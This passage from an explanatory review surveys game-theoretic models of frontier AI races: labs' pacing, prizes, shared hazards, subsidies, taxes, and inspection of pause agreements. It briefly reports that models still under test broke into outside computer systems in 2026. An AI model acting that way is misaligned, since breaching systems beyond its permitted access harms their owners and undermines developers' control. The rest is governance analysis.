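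If there is no catastrophe, a player's chance of winning depends on its looseness compared with everyone else's. In the simplest case, a player twice as loose as its only rival wins two times out of three. Let π be the value of winning divided by the loss from a catastrophe, and suppose the risk rises in proportion to the looseness of the least careful player. With N players, the chance of catastrophe p in the safest equilibrium satisfies

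p / (1 − p) = π(N − 1) / [N(N + π)].

The right-hand side falls as N grows if there are at least two players and π is less than 1. With more rivals, a little extra looseness is less likely to win the player the prize but just as likely to destroy the player.

The assumption that reverses the usual result is about whose carelessness matters. For Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner can cause a disaster, so a team with a one in ten chance of winning bears only a tenth of the expected cost of its own carelessness. In Polborn's model a player can trigger the catastrophe whether or not it wins, so it bears the full cost however many rivals it has. If only the winner's choice mattered in the same model, the equation would become

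p / (1 − p) = π(N − 1) / [N(1 + π)],

and its right-hand side rises with N. A fixed pool of resources isn't needed for the reversal, though sharing one can leave each firm with less to spend on safety.

The table shows the chance of catastrophe when the benefit of winning is half as large as the harm from a catastrophe. In the last column, each player has its own threshold instead of a shared one, so each adds a separate risk.

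| Players | Least careful player sets the risk | Winner alone sets the risk | Each player adds a separate risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 9% | 14% | 17% |
| 3 | 9% | 18% | 24% |
| 5 | 7% | 21% | 30% |
| 10 | 4% | 23% | 34% |

Individual players are equally careful in the first and last columns. With separate thresholds, each of ten players runs a risk of only 4%, compared with 9% for each of two, but the total risk doubles because there are more players. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which separates the effect of the prize from that of the shared risk, reports a similar pattern. If each lab adds its own fixed hazard, labs may put less of their computing power into research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases the paper calculates.

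Polborn's encouraging result applies to AI only if any developer could cause the catastrophe and all developers share one danger, so that an approach that is safe for one is safe for all. The first condition seems likely to hold. The second is plausible for some dangers, for instance if every developer relies on the same method of controlling its models and the method fails beyond a certain level of capability. It is much less plausible for accidents that come from one company's badly run test or stolen model. More developers probably mean more total risk, even if each has some reason to be more careful.

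Even with a common threshold, the benefit of extra players isn't guaranteed. There is also always an equilibrium in which everyone drops all restraint, because a player that becomes more careful alone only lowers its chance of winning. Polborn also assumes that the prize is worth no more than the loss from a catastrophe, but it may be worth more to a company whose shareholders can lose only their investment. If winning is worth three times the loss, the risk rises from 23% with two players to 25% with three before falling.

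In this model, a developer can't make the race safer by setting a careful example, because the least careful player determines the risk. All players end up with the same level of restraint, even if they value winning differently, and the player that wants the prize most determines that level. If a small technical advantage is nearly certain to decide the contest, the only equilibrium is for everyone to drop all restraint, even when all of them value the prize far less than they fear the catastrophe.

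## How much of the race comes from the prize, and whether safety work is offset by speed

Two forces make a developer go faster than the developers would choose as a group. One is the prize for arriving first or leading. The other is the hazard externality, the risk that a developer's speed imposes on its rivals and that it therefore ignores. Sharing the winnings would weaken the first, while liability for rivals' losses would address the second, so it helps to know which is stronger. The economist Li Gan separates them in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

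### What a month of delay is worth

Gan's model covers a *takeoff period*, which starts when AI can automate the engineering behind AI and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to put into capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all the labs have at stake. If no catastrophe occurs, every lab ends up with a valuable business, and one also wins the prize.

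A powerful model is dangerous for as long as it is in use, and training a stronger one is dangerous because nobody yet knows its properties. Safety research reduces both dangers, and the knowledge it produces also makes later models safer. In the baseline, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by 64%.

Delay therefore exposes the labs to each model for longer, but they know more about safety when they reach the next one. Gan adds up the hazard rate over the whole period to get a cumulative hazard, H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75% chance corresponds to an H of 1.39. At racing speed, the extra knowledge from one more month lowers H by about 0.11, and the extra exposure raises it by a little under 0.03. The net reduction is 0.083, or 8.3% a month, which Gan calls the value of a month. If every lab waited that month, the chance of catastrophe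 would fall from 75% to about 73%.

These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. Four of them come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group assumed three leading companies, a takeoff period of 18 months at full speed, a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover at that speed, and a chance of about 40% if the government capped each company's risk. It gave the figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about them. Gan also assumed, among other things, that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research.

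### When a lab accepts delay

Let N be the number of labs and r the monthly discount rate, which is how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later. Let p be the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. Let k be the contest sensitivity, where each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival to the prize by e^k.

In the baseline, N is 3, r is 0.25%, p is 50% and k is 7.5%. A lab a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level.

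If a common rule makes every lab wait one more month, no lab's chance of winning changes, so the only downside is that the payoffs come later. The labs gain from the rule as long as the value of a month, V, is at least r.

A lab that waits alone during a race makes a different calculation.

1. It reduces only the danger from its own models, so the total hazard falls by V/N. Its rivals benefit too, but it doesn't count their gain.
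2. Its own payoff comes a month later, which costs it r.
3. Its chance of winning falls. As a fraction of its expected payoff, this costs k(N − 1)p/N.

The lab accepts the delay if V/N is at least r + k(N − 1)p/N. Multiplying by N gives

V ≥ Nr + k(N − 1)p.

With the baseline values, waiting reduces the lab's payoff by 2.75%, of which 0.25% comes from delay and 2.5% from a lower chance of winning. Because the lab gets only a third of the full hazard reduction, V must be three times that loss, or about 8.3%, to justify waiting. That is 33 times the 0.25% that would justify a month's delay under a common rule.

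As labs slow down, they learn more about safety before the dangerous stages, so there is less danger left for another month to remove. V therefore falls, and the labs stop slowing down when it reaches the required level. The table shows where that happens. The 37 months in the second row come from putting the paper's research share into its formula for arrival dates.

| What affects the labs' choices | Required value of a month | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
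| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prize and hazard externality (a race) | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (a common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule nearly stops capability research, but the labs still finish within six years because their total computing power doubles every six months. A government worried about foreign rivals might not accept such a long delay. If the rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best research share would be 7.7%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 47%.

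### The prize's share of the danger

Moving from a race to a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%, a drop of 69 percentage points. The prize's share of that drop depends on whether it is removed before or after the hazard externality. Removing the prize first lowers the chance by 63 points, or 91% of the drop. Removing the externality first lowers the chance to 33%, and removing the prize then lowers it by the remaining 27 points, or 39% of the drop. The average of the two shares is 65%.

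The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the benefit of its caution needs three times as much hazard reduction to make up for any loss, including a lower chance of the prize. Either force alone would produce a much slower race, so a policy that removed just one could help a lot.

The prize's large share comes partly from how Gan set up the calculation. The paper assumes that racing labs put 50% of their computing power into research, then chooses the k that makes this an equilibrium, rather than measuring the pull of the prize. The prize therefore accounts for whatever discounting and the hazard externality don't. The result still shows that those two alone could not make labs race this fast if a month of delay were worth 8.3%.

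If the danger is lower, a month is worth less and the prize explains less of the gap. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the prize accounts for 69% of the gap if it is counted first and 20% if it is counted second, or 44% on average. If the chance is below about 12%, discounting and the externality alone would push labs past the assumed speed. The 91% figure is therefore a poor guide for anyone who thinks a catastrophe is fairly unlikely.

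Other inputs matter too:

- If a head start mattered half as much, labs would put 8% of their computing power into research and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%. If it mattered twice as much, the figures would be 95% and 81%.
- If the takeoff period at full speed were shorter than about 13 months, no value of k would make 50% research an equilibrium. At the baseline k, labs would race at the maximum of 95%.
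- If safety researchers learned nothing during the delay, waiting would only add exposure. Labs would then have no reason to slow down, even under a common rule.

The model also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, and leaves customer income out of the labs' payoffs. The common rule is the best one for the labs themselves. It doesn't count harm to everyone else, which would be a reason to go slower, or the public's benefit from better AI, which would be a reason to go faster.

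### More labs, or one careful lab

Each lab races harder when there are more labs, because it bears a smaller part of the hazard and has more rivals from whom it can take the prize. The required value of a month is 5.0% with two labs, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. Two labs would put 11% of their computing power into research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. Four or five would put in the maximum of 95%, finish in under 15 months and face an 81% chance of catastrophe. Each lab keeps its own computing power when another joins, unlike the firms that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues modelled, which divide a fixed pool of resources.

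One lab's restraint helps much less than a common rule. Suppose one of the three labs cuts its research share to 0.06%, the level the common rule would set. Its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. Most of that fall comes from the lab's own cut, since the paper's formulas give a chance of about 61% if the rivals don't react at all. Milder restraint has similar results. If one lab cuts its share to 10%, the chance of catastrophe is 68%, compared with 52% if all three do.

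Under the same formulas, the careful lab arrives about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize drops from a third to about 1%. It is more likely to survive, but its expected payoff still falls by about a fifth, while each rival's roughly doubles. The lab would therefore have a strong reason to abandon a voluntary pledge.

Rivals may respond to one lab's restraint by speeding up. In Gan's model with N labs, when one lab slows slightly, its rivals slow too only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the business each lab keeps even if it loses. With three labs, the prize has to be worth more than three times as much. In the baseline it is worth exactly three times as much, so rivals don't change their speed in response to a very small slowdown.

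### Publishing every capability finding at once

Gan finds that if every lab published all its capability findings immediately, labs would slow to the common rule's pace even without a limit on speed. They would all work from the same knowledge and reach each level of capability at the same time, so the prize would no longer reward speed.

Publication would also remove the hazard externality. With three labs, extra research by one would bring everyone's arrival forward by a third as much as the same extra research by all three, and would add a third as much to the hazard. Because the benefit and the danger shrink in the same proportion, the lab would weigh them as the group would. It would accept another month of delay whenever V was at least r.

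The free-riding that can weaken safety research when rivals share their findings would make this race safer, because it would slow work on capability.

Real publication falls short of this ideal. If a lab published everything six months late, its head start would still multiply its odds of beating a rival by about 1.6. Labs could also keep their best work secret, and foreign rivals could use whatever American labs published. The AI Futures Project has recommended making all AI research public as part of an international deal. It finds the idea less attractive for the United States alone, though it says this depends on whether Chinese companies would steal the findings anyway. Chinese developers already publish model weights, but this is a much weaker form of openness because it reveals a finished model and not the research behind it.

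### When safer methods lead to faster work

Even if the prize and the externality both remain, developers could try to make the race safer through more or better safety research. But they may respond to that research by speeding up, because another month of delay removes less danger once they know more about safety.

Gan calculates that if each month of safety research produced 25% more knowledge and labs kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But labs would respond by raising their research share from 50% to 61%, so the chance would fall only to 66%. If safety research became twice as productive, the chance would be 32% at the old speed and 44% after the labs sped up. In the cases Gan calculates, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain, so better safety research still makes the race a good deal safer.

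Requiring more safety research has a similar result. If every lab had to put 25% of its computing power into safety instead of 5%, racing labs would raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6%. Without that increase, it would have fallen to about 46%, by the paper's equations. If the labs also followed a common rule on speed, the same safety share would lower it to 4.1%. In this model, the White House accord of September 2026 could reduce the risk only to a limited extent, because it covers safety controls and audits but not speed.

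The labs in that calculation leave no computing power for customers because customer income doesn't count towards their payoffs. Real companies value that income, so they would probably speed up less. The effect on speed also depends on where the computing power for safety comes from. A companion paper by Gan, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), points out that taking it from capability research slows the frontier while customers keep their share. Taking it from customers doesn't slow the frontier.

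The AI Futures Project's proposal would prevent this response. It suggests that companies might have to spend at least 70% of their computing power on customers and 25% on safety, which leaves 5% for capability research. With those shares, Gan's equations give a chance of catastrophe of about 12%. The AI Futures Project expects some of the safety work to raise capability too, by as much as another 5% of research would, which would increase the chance to about 19%. With 5% for capability research but only 5% for safety, the chance is 40%. The limit on speed and the extra safety work both lower the risk a lot, and the labs can't trade one for the other.

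### Risk compensation

People often take more risk when an activity becomes safer, which is called risk compensation. Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds tools for studying AI competition, compares the effect to seatbelts and bicycle helmets in its post *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*. With seatbelts and helmets, the added risk usually reduces the safety benefit without cancelling it. Competition can make the effect stronger, because a company that can run its AI more safely can instead run a more capable AI at the old level of risk.

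Under some conditions, a safety improvement can leave everyone worse off. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states competing to deploy a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but is also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both.

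In one of their examples, one state is ahead and neither minds losing very much. A disaster counts as −1 and losing as −0.3. The states' behaviour depends on the chance that an attempt with the most powerful version causes a disaster:

- Below about 17%, both states deploy their most powerful version straight away.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind waits.
- Above about 20%, both wait, and if the state that is behind catches up, they deploy the weaker version.

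Suppose researchers reduce the danger of each attempt from 22% to 16%. In the model, this leads the states to stop waiting, and the overall chance of disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%. Reducing the danger further, to 5% per attempt, would still leave the overall chance at about 5%, slightly higher than before any improvement.

A reversal this large depends partly on the design of the model. The states can choose from only a few versions, so a small improvement can make them jump to a much riskier one. They can also wait for a perfectly safe version, although Stafford and colleagues report largely similar results without it. Modeling Cooperation uses a related model, also by Trager, Stafford, Dafoe and others. It considers a rise in total risk highly unlikely in practice because that result requires restrictive assumptions. For most safety research, Gan's partial offset therefore seems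 a better guess than a complete reversal.

Both models of risk compensation suggest that safety research is most useful when competitors are already being reckless. If they are deploying the most powerful technology they can, a safety improvement can't lead them to deploy anything stronger. In the example from Stafford and colleagues, this happens when the danger of each attempt is already below 17%, or at higher levels of danger when the states mind losing more. Small improvements are more likely to backfire when competitors are holding back because of the risk. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might then wait to share their results until they can make the technology much safer, or work on a less powerful version that states could use instead.

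### Cheaper computing power and subsidies

A government could also try to influence safety through the price of computing power. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Cheaper computing power lets them increase both, so the effect on risk depends on whether safety or performance grows faster.

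They describe safety by the odds that a developer causes no disaster. These odds are

s = A × X^α × P^(−θ),

where X is the computing power spent on safety, P is performance, and A is how productive safety spending is. A higher α means that safety improves faster with computing power, and a higher θ means that stronger systems are harder to make safe. Performance grows with the computing power spent on it, raised to the power β. For identical developers, a higher price makes the race safer exactly when θ is greater than α/β.

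For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5, and each developer has an 80% chance of avoiding a disaster, or odds of 4 to 1. Chips get cheaper, and each developer doubles both kinds of spending. If θ is 1.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster fall to 3.4 to 1, or 77%, and if θ is 0.5, they rise to 4.8 to 1, or 83%. Nobody knows the value of θ for frontier AI, so the model can't show whether cheaper chips make the race safer.

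Subsidizing one developer's computing power can bring the chance of a disaster close to zero whatever the value of θ, but the subsidy may have to be enormous. If computing power becomes cheap enough for that developer, its rivals can hardly compete, and it can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can increase the risk, because the developer may use it to race while its rivals still have a chance. Even a very large subsidy is not guaranteed to bring the risk close to zero if developers value stronger AI for its own sake as well as the fixed reward for winning.

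Choosing whom to help with a moderate subsidy is harder. Jensen and colleagues find that the best choice depends on how much harder stronger systems are to make safe. If they are only slightly harder, helping the weaker developer can be better, since a developer that falls further behind cuts corners. If they are much harder, helping the more productive developer is usually better, because a larger lead relieves the pressure on it. If they are extremely hard to make safe, giving no subsidy is best. *Safety Not Guaranteed* likewise finds that a capable developer that is behind and desperate to win can be especially dangerous.

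Subsidising the more careful of two developers can backfire because it makes the less careful one cut corners to keep up. The careful developer would cut fewer corners if its rival got the money. Suppose one developer believes safety is hard to achieve, the other believes it is easy, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Helping the first developer is better if their beliefs are far enough apart, but helping the second can be better if the difference is modest. Helping the less careful developer is also often better when the careful one simply fears a disaster more.

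Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model for many combinations of inputs, so the patterns are not mathematically proven. They do give reason to doubt that a moderate subsidy for a developer with a good safety reputation would automatically help.

### Taxing cooperation that speeds up development

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes paying for safety research out of the gains from cooperation. Rival labs could profit by sharing computing power, data or designs, but this would bring dangerous AI closer. A new body would arrange such deals and charge a Pigouvian tax, equal to the harm an activity does to others. It would spend the money on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Labs could take part voluntarily, so the scheme would not need a world government.

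Suppose, as in the example of Tan's model, that AGI would be worth 50 to each of two labs and a catastrophe would cost 200. A deal raises the value of each lab's AGI by 1%, for a total gain of 1, and brings deployment forward from 10 years to 9.9. If the earlier deployment raises the chance of catastrophe from 36.8% to 37.2%, the expected loss grows by about 0.74. The labs would pay that amount in tax and keep about 0.26 of the gain. If a catastrophe cost 400, the tax would be about 1.5 and they would drop the deal.

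The tax revenue would speed up safety research and eventually close the "suicide region", in which the countries in Tan's model race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off. For this to work, the labs would have to find the tax cheaper than arranging deals themselves, and the body would have to start well before AGI was close. Growth in the fund also has diminishing returns: if safety research starts from a low level, doubling the number of deals shortens the time needed by only about 29%.

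The proposal fails if too much of the funded research also makes AI more capable, because each extra deal then speeds up the race more than it improves safety, so a bigger fund doesn't help. Kapelko would fund only projects whose results have a low measured correlation with general capability, but accepts that researchers have no agreed way to decide which projects qualify in interpretability, the study of how AI models work inside.

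The AI Futures Project's safety requirement faces the same difficulty, which it tries to address by making companies publish the results, and most of the code, from research done with the required computing power. A company that used this computing power for capability research would pay for the work itself, while its competitors would also benefit. But companies might keep their best models and methods out of the experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the safety research less useful. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting at about 5% of computing power, a share small enough to do little harm even if companies spent it all on capability, and raising it to around 25% only if the research turns out to improve safety.

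## When rivals can slow down without being forced

A developer that slows down this month can speed up again next month if its rivals don't follow. The labs modeled in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* can't do this, because each chooses one research share for the whole takeoff period. Restraint is more likely when firms can watch each other and respond.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

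In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when two profit-seeking firms would keep to a safe pace without government involvement. Their model has four parts.

1. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. At 1 it races, at 0 it pauses, and its capability is the sum of its past speeds.
2. A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. It stands for the capability that safety research and institutions can cope with.
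3. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the leading firm passes it, both firms face a hazard rate of a disaster that would end all their profits. The hazard may grow with the distance above the threshold, and a pause doesn't end it until the threshold catches up.
4. A firm's profit grows at rate a with its own capability and falls at rate b with its rival's, where a is larger than b.

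In this model, pacing means advancing at speed g along the threshold. The firms keep improving their models but never face the danger.

Suppose a is 2, b is 1, g is 0.5 and the discount rate r is 3. For each unit of current profit, pacing together forever is worth 1 / [r − g(a − b)] = 1/2.5 = 0.4 to each firm. If the hazard above the threshold is always 0.9, racing together forever is worth 1 / [r − (a − b) + 0.9] = 1/2.9 = 0.345, so both firms would rather pace. If the hazard grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh use the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable.

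### Three levels of danger

The paper's main theorem compares the effective hazard with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, which are 0.5 and 1 in the example. It covers strategies in which a firm's speed depends only on the current capabilities and the threshold, and it requires an equilibrium to hold from every starting point.

| Effective hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
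| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| 0.5 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 1 | No | Yes |

The cutoffs reflect the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing down. Slowing from 1 to g lowers its profit growth by (1 − g)a, or 1 in the example. If its rival slows down too, the firm regains (1 − g)b, or 0.5, because the rival takes less of its profit. A joint slowdown therefore lowers each firm's profit growth by 0.5, and is worth it if it removes a hazard above 0.5. A firm that slows down alone loses the full 1, so the hazard has to be above 1. Slowing down alone also helps only while the firm is ahead, because a firm that is level with a racing rival can't keep the leading capability below the threshold.

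Even when pacing is an equilibrium, firms that start too far above the threshold will keep racing. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the formulas imply that two equally capable firms would pause for the threshold to catch up only if they were at most 0.06 above it. They would exceed that gap after racing for about 0.12 time units. With a larger gap, they would lose more from missed growth and continued danger during the wait than they would gain from reaching safety.

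Faster safety progress or a smaller gain from capability lowers both cutoffs. Patience helps if the hazard grows with distance, because a patient firm cares more about the greater danger later in the race.

### Why one firm's slowdown can fail

Between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, as in an assurance game. In one of the paper's examples, the leader is on the threshold with a capability of 0.20, its rival is at 0.10, and the effective hazard is 0.9. The leader slows to the safe pace and the rival races, so the rival catches up after 0.2 time units. During that time the leader's profit stays flat, because its own progress raises its profit as much as the rival's progress lowers it.

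If both firms race after the slowdown, the leader's total payoff is 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The slowdown briefly postpones the danger but uses up the leader's advantage, so a leader that expects a race has no reason to slow down.

If the rival instead paced after catching up, the same slowdown would be worth 0.370. By slowing down, the leader risks losing about 0.005 and could gain about 0.025, so on these numbers it should try if it thinks its rival is more than 17% likely to pace. The threshold is this low only if the leader would notice at once that the rival was still racing.

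AI executives have described similar preferences. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that at Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Such remarks don't commit their firms to anything, but they fit the middle range better than the lowest one, in which a firm would race even if it were sure its rival would pace.

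### The threat to race forever

Firms can also base their behaviour on what both have done before. Under a *grim trigger*, both firms pace until one of them races, and then both race forever. If each firm sees the other's speed immediately, neither has a reason to race first, because a firm that does gets 0.345 in the example instead of 0.4.

The threat must be believable, and it is between the cutoffs because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, a grim trigger can sustain permanent pacing exactly when each firm values pacing together at least as much as racing together at every later point on the path. This result holds for many kinds of profit function. Above the upper cutoff, a firm that was ahead would rather slow down than carry out the threat, but the pacing strategy in the theorem works without that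 threat.

Under a grim trigger, if one developer mistook an ordinary release for a breach, the two would race forever. The model rules this out by assuming that both developers have perfect information about each other's capabilities. A shorter punishment would let them resume cooperating after a mistake, but it would also be a weaker deterrent against real breaches.

Firms can also cooperate in ways that are unsafe. If they are patient enough (r plus the hazard must be less than a), the threat of a race can sustain an arrangement in which they take turns at risky development above the threshold. Each tolerates the other's turn because its own is coming, and both earn more than they would by pacing. In the example r is too high for this, but the possibility means that an agreement that satisfies the developers does not prove the pace is safe.

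### Progress that rivals can't see

A developer normally has a stronger model in-house for some time before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a delay, L, between building a model and deploying it. They assume that rivals see a model only when it is deployed, and that only deployed models bring profit or danger.

Suppose one firm secretly starts to race. Its rival finds out L later, when the firm releases its first unexpectedly strong model, and starts racing too. But the rival's faster models take another L to come out, and by then the first firm leads by (1 − g)L in deployed capability. It keeps that lead because neither firm can go faster than 1.

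With a constant hazard h, breaking away is worth

B(L) = (1 − e^(−mL)) / m + e^(−mL) / (r − a + b + h), where m = r − a + bg + h.

The first part is the profit earned while the rival's deployed models still keep to the safe pace, and the second is the profit after both race. When h is 0.9, m is 2.4 and the formula becomes

B(L) = 1/2.4 − e^(−2.4L) × (1/2.4 − 1/2.9) = 0.4167 − 0.0718e^(−2.4L).

Pacing survives as long as B(L) is at most 0.4. B(L) equals 0.4 when e^(−2.4L) is 0.232, which gives a delay of about 0.61. At that delay, the cheating firm ends with a lead of 0.3 and earns about 36% more than it would if its rival were level. The same calculation for other hazards gives the following limits.

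| Hazard above the threshold | Value of racing together | Longest delay at which pacing survives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.417 | Pacing always fails |
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | 0.333 or less | Any delay |

The model's time unit has no fixed length, so these delays are not forecasts in months. A discount rate of 3 would make the unit 30 years if firms discounted profits at 10% a year, or two and a half years if they discounted them at 10% a month.

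A firm gains more from racing in secret the longer its rival takes to find out, and the rival need not wait for a release to find out. If models took a full time unit to reach the market, secret racing would be worth 0.410 and pacing would collapse. If an outside evaluator working within each company reported a change of pace after 0.3 time units, secret racing would be worth only 0.382. Fudenberg and Koh suggest giving this job to an organisation such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The evaluator would have to report how capable the internal models were and how fast they were improving, but not how the developer built them. Each firm could benefit from committing to such reports, because without them its rival has no reason to trust it.

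Disclosure makes the most difference when the hazard is in the middle range. If the hazard is below 0.5, both firms prefer a race that everyone can see. Racing together also remains an equilibrium at every delay, so disclosure makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

In 2026, models still under test broke into outside computer systems, which contradicts the assumption that unreleased models are harmless. If danger starts when a firm builds a model, secret racing becomes less attractive, because the firm runs the risk before it earns anything. But a firm that still races in secret exposes its rival to a danger the rival doesn't know about.

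### When more transparency makes things worse

In *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier model, Fudenberg and Koh find that faster news of a rival's stopping can hurt before it helps. In this model, a firm that stops can't restart, and the danger ends once both firms have stopped. Each firm learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay, and it can't be sure that its rival is rational, because some firms would never stop.

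In one example, each firm sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. (Trust this low can be enough because the danger is so great that racing forever is worth little.) The result depends on how long news of a stop takes to arrive:

- If it takes about three time units on average, two rational firms can both stop at the start, though they may also race forever. Waiting for proof would mean a long spell of danger.
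- If it takes one time unit, rational firms never stop. Waiting for proof is now cheap enough that each would rather let the other go first.
- If it takes half a time unit, a firm can afford to stop first, because a rational rival will soon notice and follow.

A small improvement in monitoring could therefore destroy an agreement that relied on both sides stopping together. This doesn't happen in the September model, which is probably closer to the developers' situation because a company that pauses training can start again. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that close rivals may cut safety when they learn each other's capabilities. Neither of Fudenberg and Koh's models could show this, because their firms choose only how fast to go.

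### How long inspectors have to catch a breach

*Agreements Have a Clock*, also by Gan, applies similar reasoning to a pause between two countries. The follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped completely. Most of the follower's early progress comes from copying the leader's discoveries, and it has less left to copy as it gets closer. If the follower secretly continues, the leader has those 12 months to discover the project and restart its own.

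In the example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it breaks out and the other doesn't respond in time. If inspectors have a chance q of exposing the project within the window, breaking out has an expected payoff of 3.2 − 2.2q. This is no better than pausing once q reaches about 32%, so monitoring can deter cheating without being close to certain to catch it. At that level, a country that did cheat would still succeed about 68% of the time.

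The window shrinks during the pause even if nobody cheats, because both countries keep adding chips and a secret project that starts later would move faster. Such a project would need 8.6 months to catch up if it started one year into the pause, and 5.7 months if it started after two. Inspectors would have to work faster, which would make monitoring more expensive. With Gan's numbers, monitoring would cost more than the countries gain from the pause once the window falls below 6.9 months.

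| Conditions | Last month in which the pause can hold |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline | 18.9 |
| The leader needs a month to restart | 14.8 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Can't begin |
| Both countries do equal safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and learns nothing from it | Can't begin |

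The dates depend on payoffs and costs that Gan chose for illustration, but in general an inspection scheme that works at the start of a pause may be too slow two years later, and closely matched rivals need faster inspection from the start. Gan assumes that being overtaken is decisive in itself. If all that mattered were reaching the end of the takeoff period first, the follower in this example would gain nothing decisive by cheating, because the leader would restart and still win.

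A very dangerous race can also make the threat to resume racing less credible. If racing carried the 80% risk of catastrophe that Gan's scenario implies, the leader would at first rather stay paused, even after a rival broke the agreement. The threat would become credible only after six months of safety research, and the agreement could then last from about month 6 to month 10.

### Technology in return for restraint

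A developer that is behind gives up its chance of winning if it agrees not to race, so it may want something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) models a deal between two states in which the leader compensates the follower with technology. The follower does no research of its own, and each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same.

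The leader is then sure to reach *transformative AI* first, an advance that brings the winner lasting benefits and the loser lasting harm. The follower gets useful technology for free, and both face fewer accidents because only one of them is trying out new discoveries. If the leader stops sharing or the follower starts researching, both go back to racing.

The deal may work only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too small nor too large. In one example, a state that does research has a 40% chance of a discovery each period, each discovery has a 10% chance of being transformative AI, and the harm from losing is four times the benefit from winning in each period. The deal then works only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. At a gap of one, the follower prefers to race because it could easily overtake. At three or more, the leader keeps its discoveries because the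 follower is unlikely to catch up. If the harm from losing only equals the benefit from winning, the leader refuses the deal at every gap because it has less to fear from a race.

Sharing technology with the follower can keep it from racing when cash payments would fail. If the leader pays cash, the gap between them grows until the follower is no longer a threat and the leader stops paying. The follower expects this and would start racing before that point, so the leader has no reason to begin paying. Sharing technology keeps the follower strong enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing.

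*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, describes three things countries could share: resources, access to AI systems, and profits. By Stafford and Trager's reasoning, the leader can cut off access and profits, just as it can cut off cash, once the follower is too far behind to object.

Some of these deals still work without full monitoring. In one extension, the follower can do research in secret, but it may still prefer to comply if transformative AI is far away or accidents would do serious harm. In another, the leader can hide its discoveries, so it hands over one piece of technology on each of several fixed dates instead of after each discovery. In both versions only one side can hide its work, which makes them easier cases than a race in which both sides can.

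Stafford and Trager compare the deal to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. The treaty is fairly good evidence that states will accept such a bargain, since those without weapons insisted on the promise of civilian technology before they signed. It is weaker evidence that sharing technology prevented the spread of weapons, because many states also had allies to protect them, and some studies found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek a bomb.

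AI developers would find the bargain harder to copy because, while a reactor is different from a bomb, a method that makes a chatbot more useful may also bring its developer closer to the capability it promised not to pursue.

### Testing the assumptions

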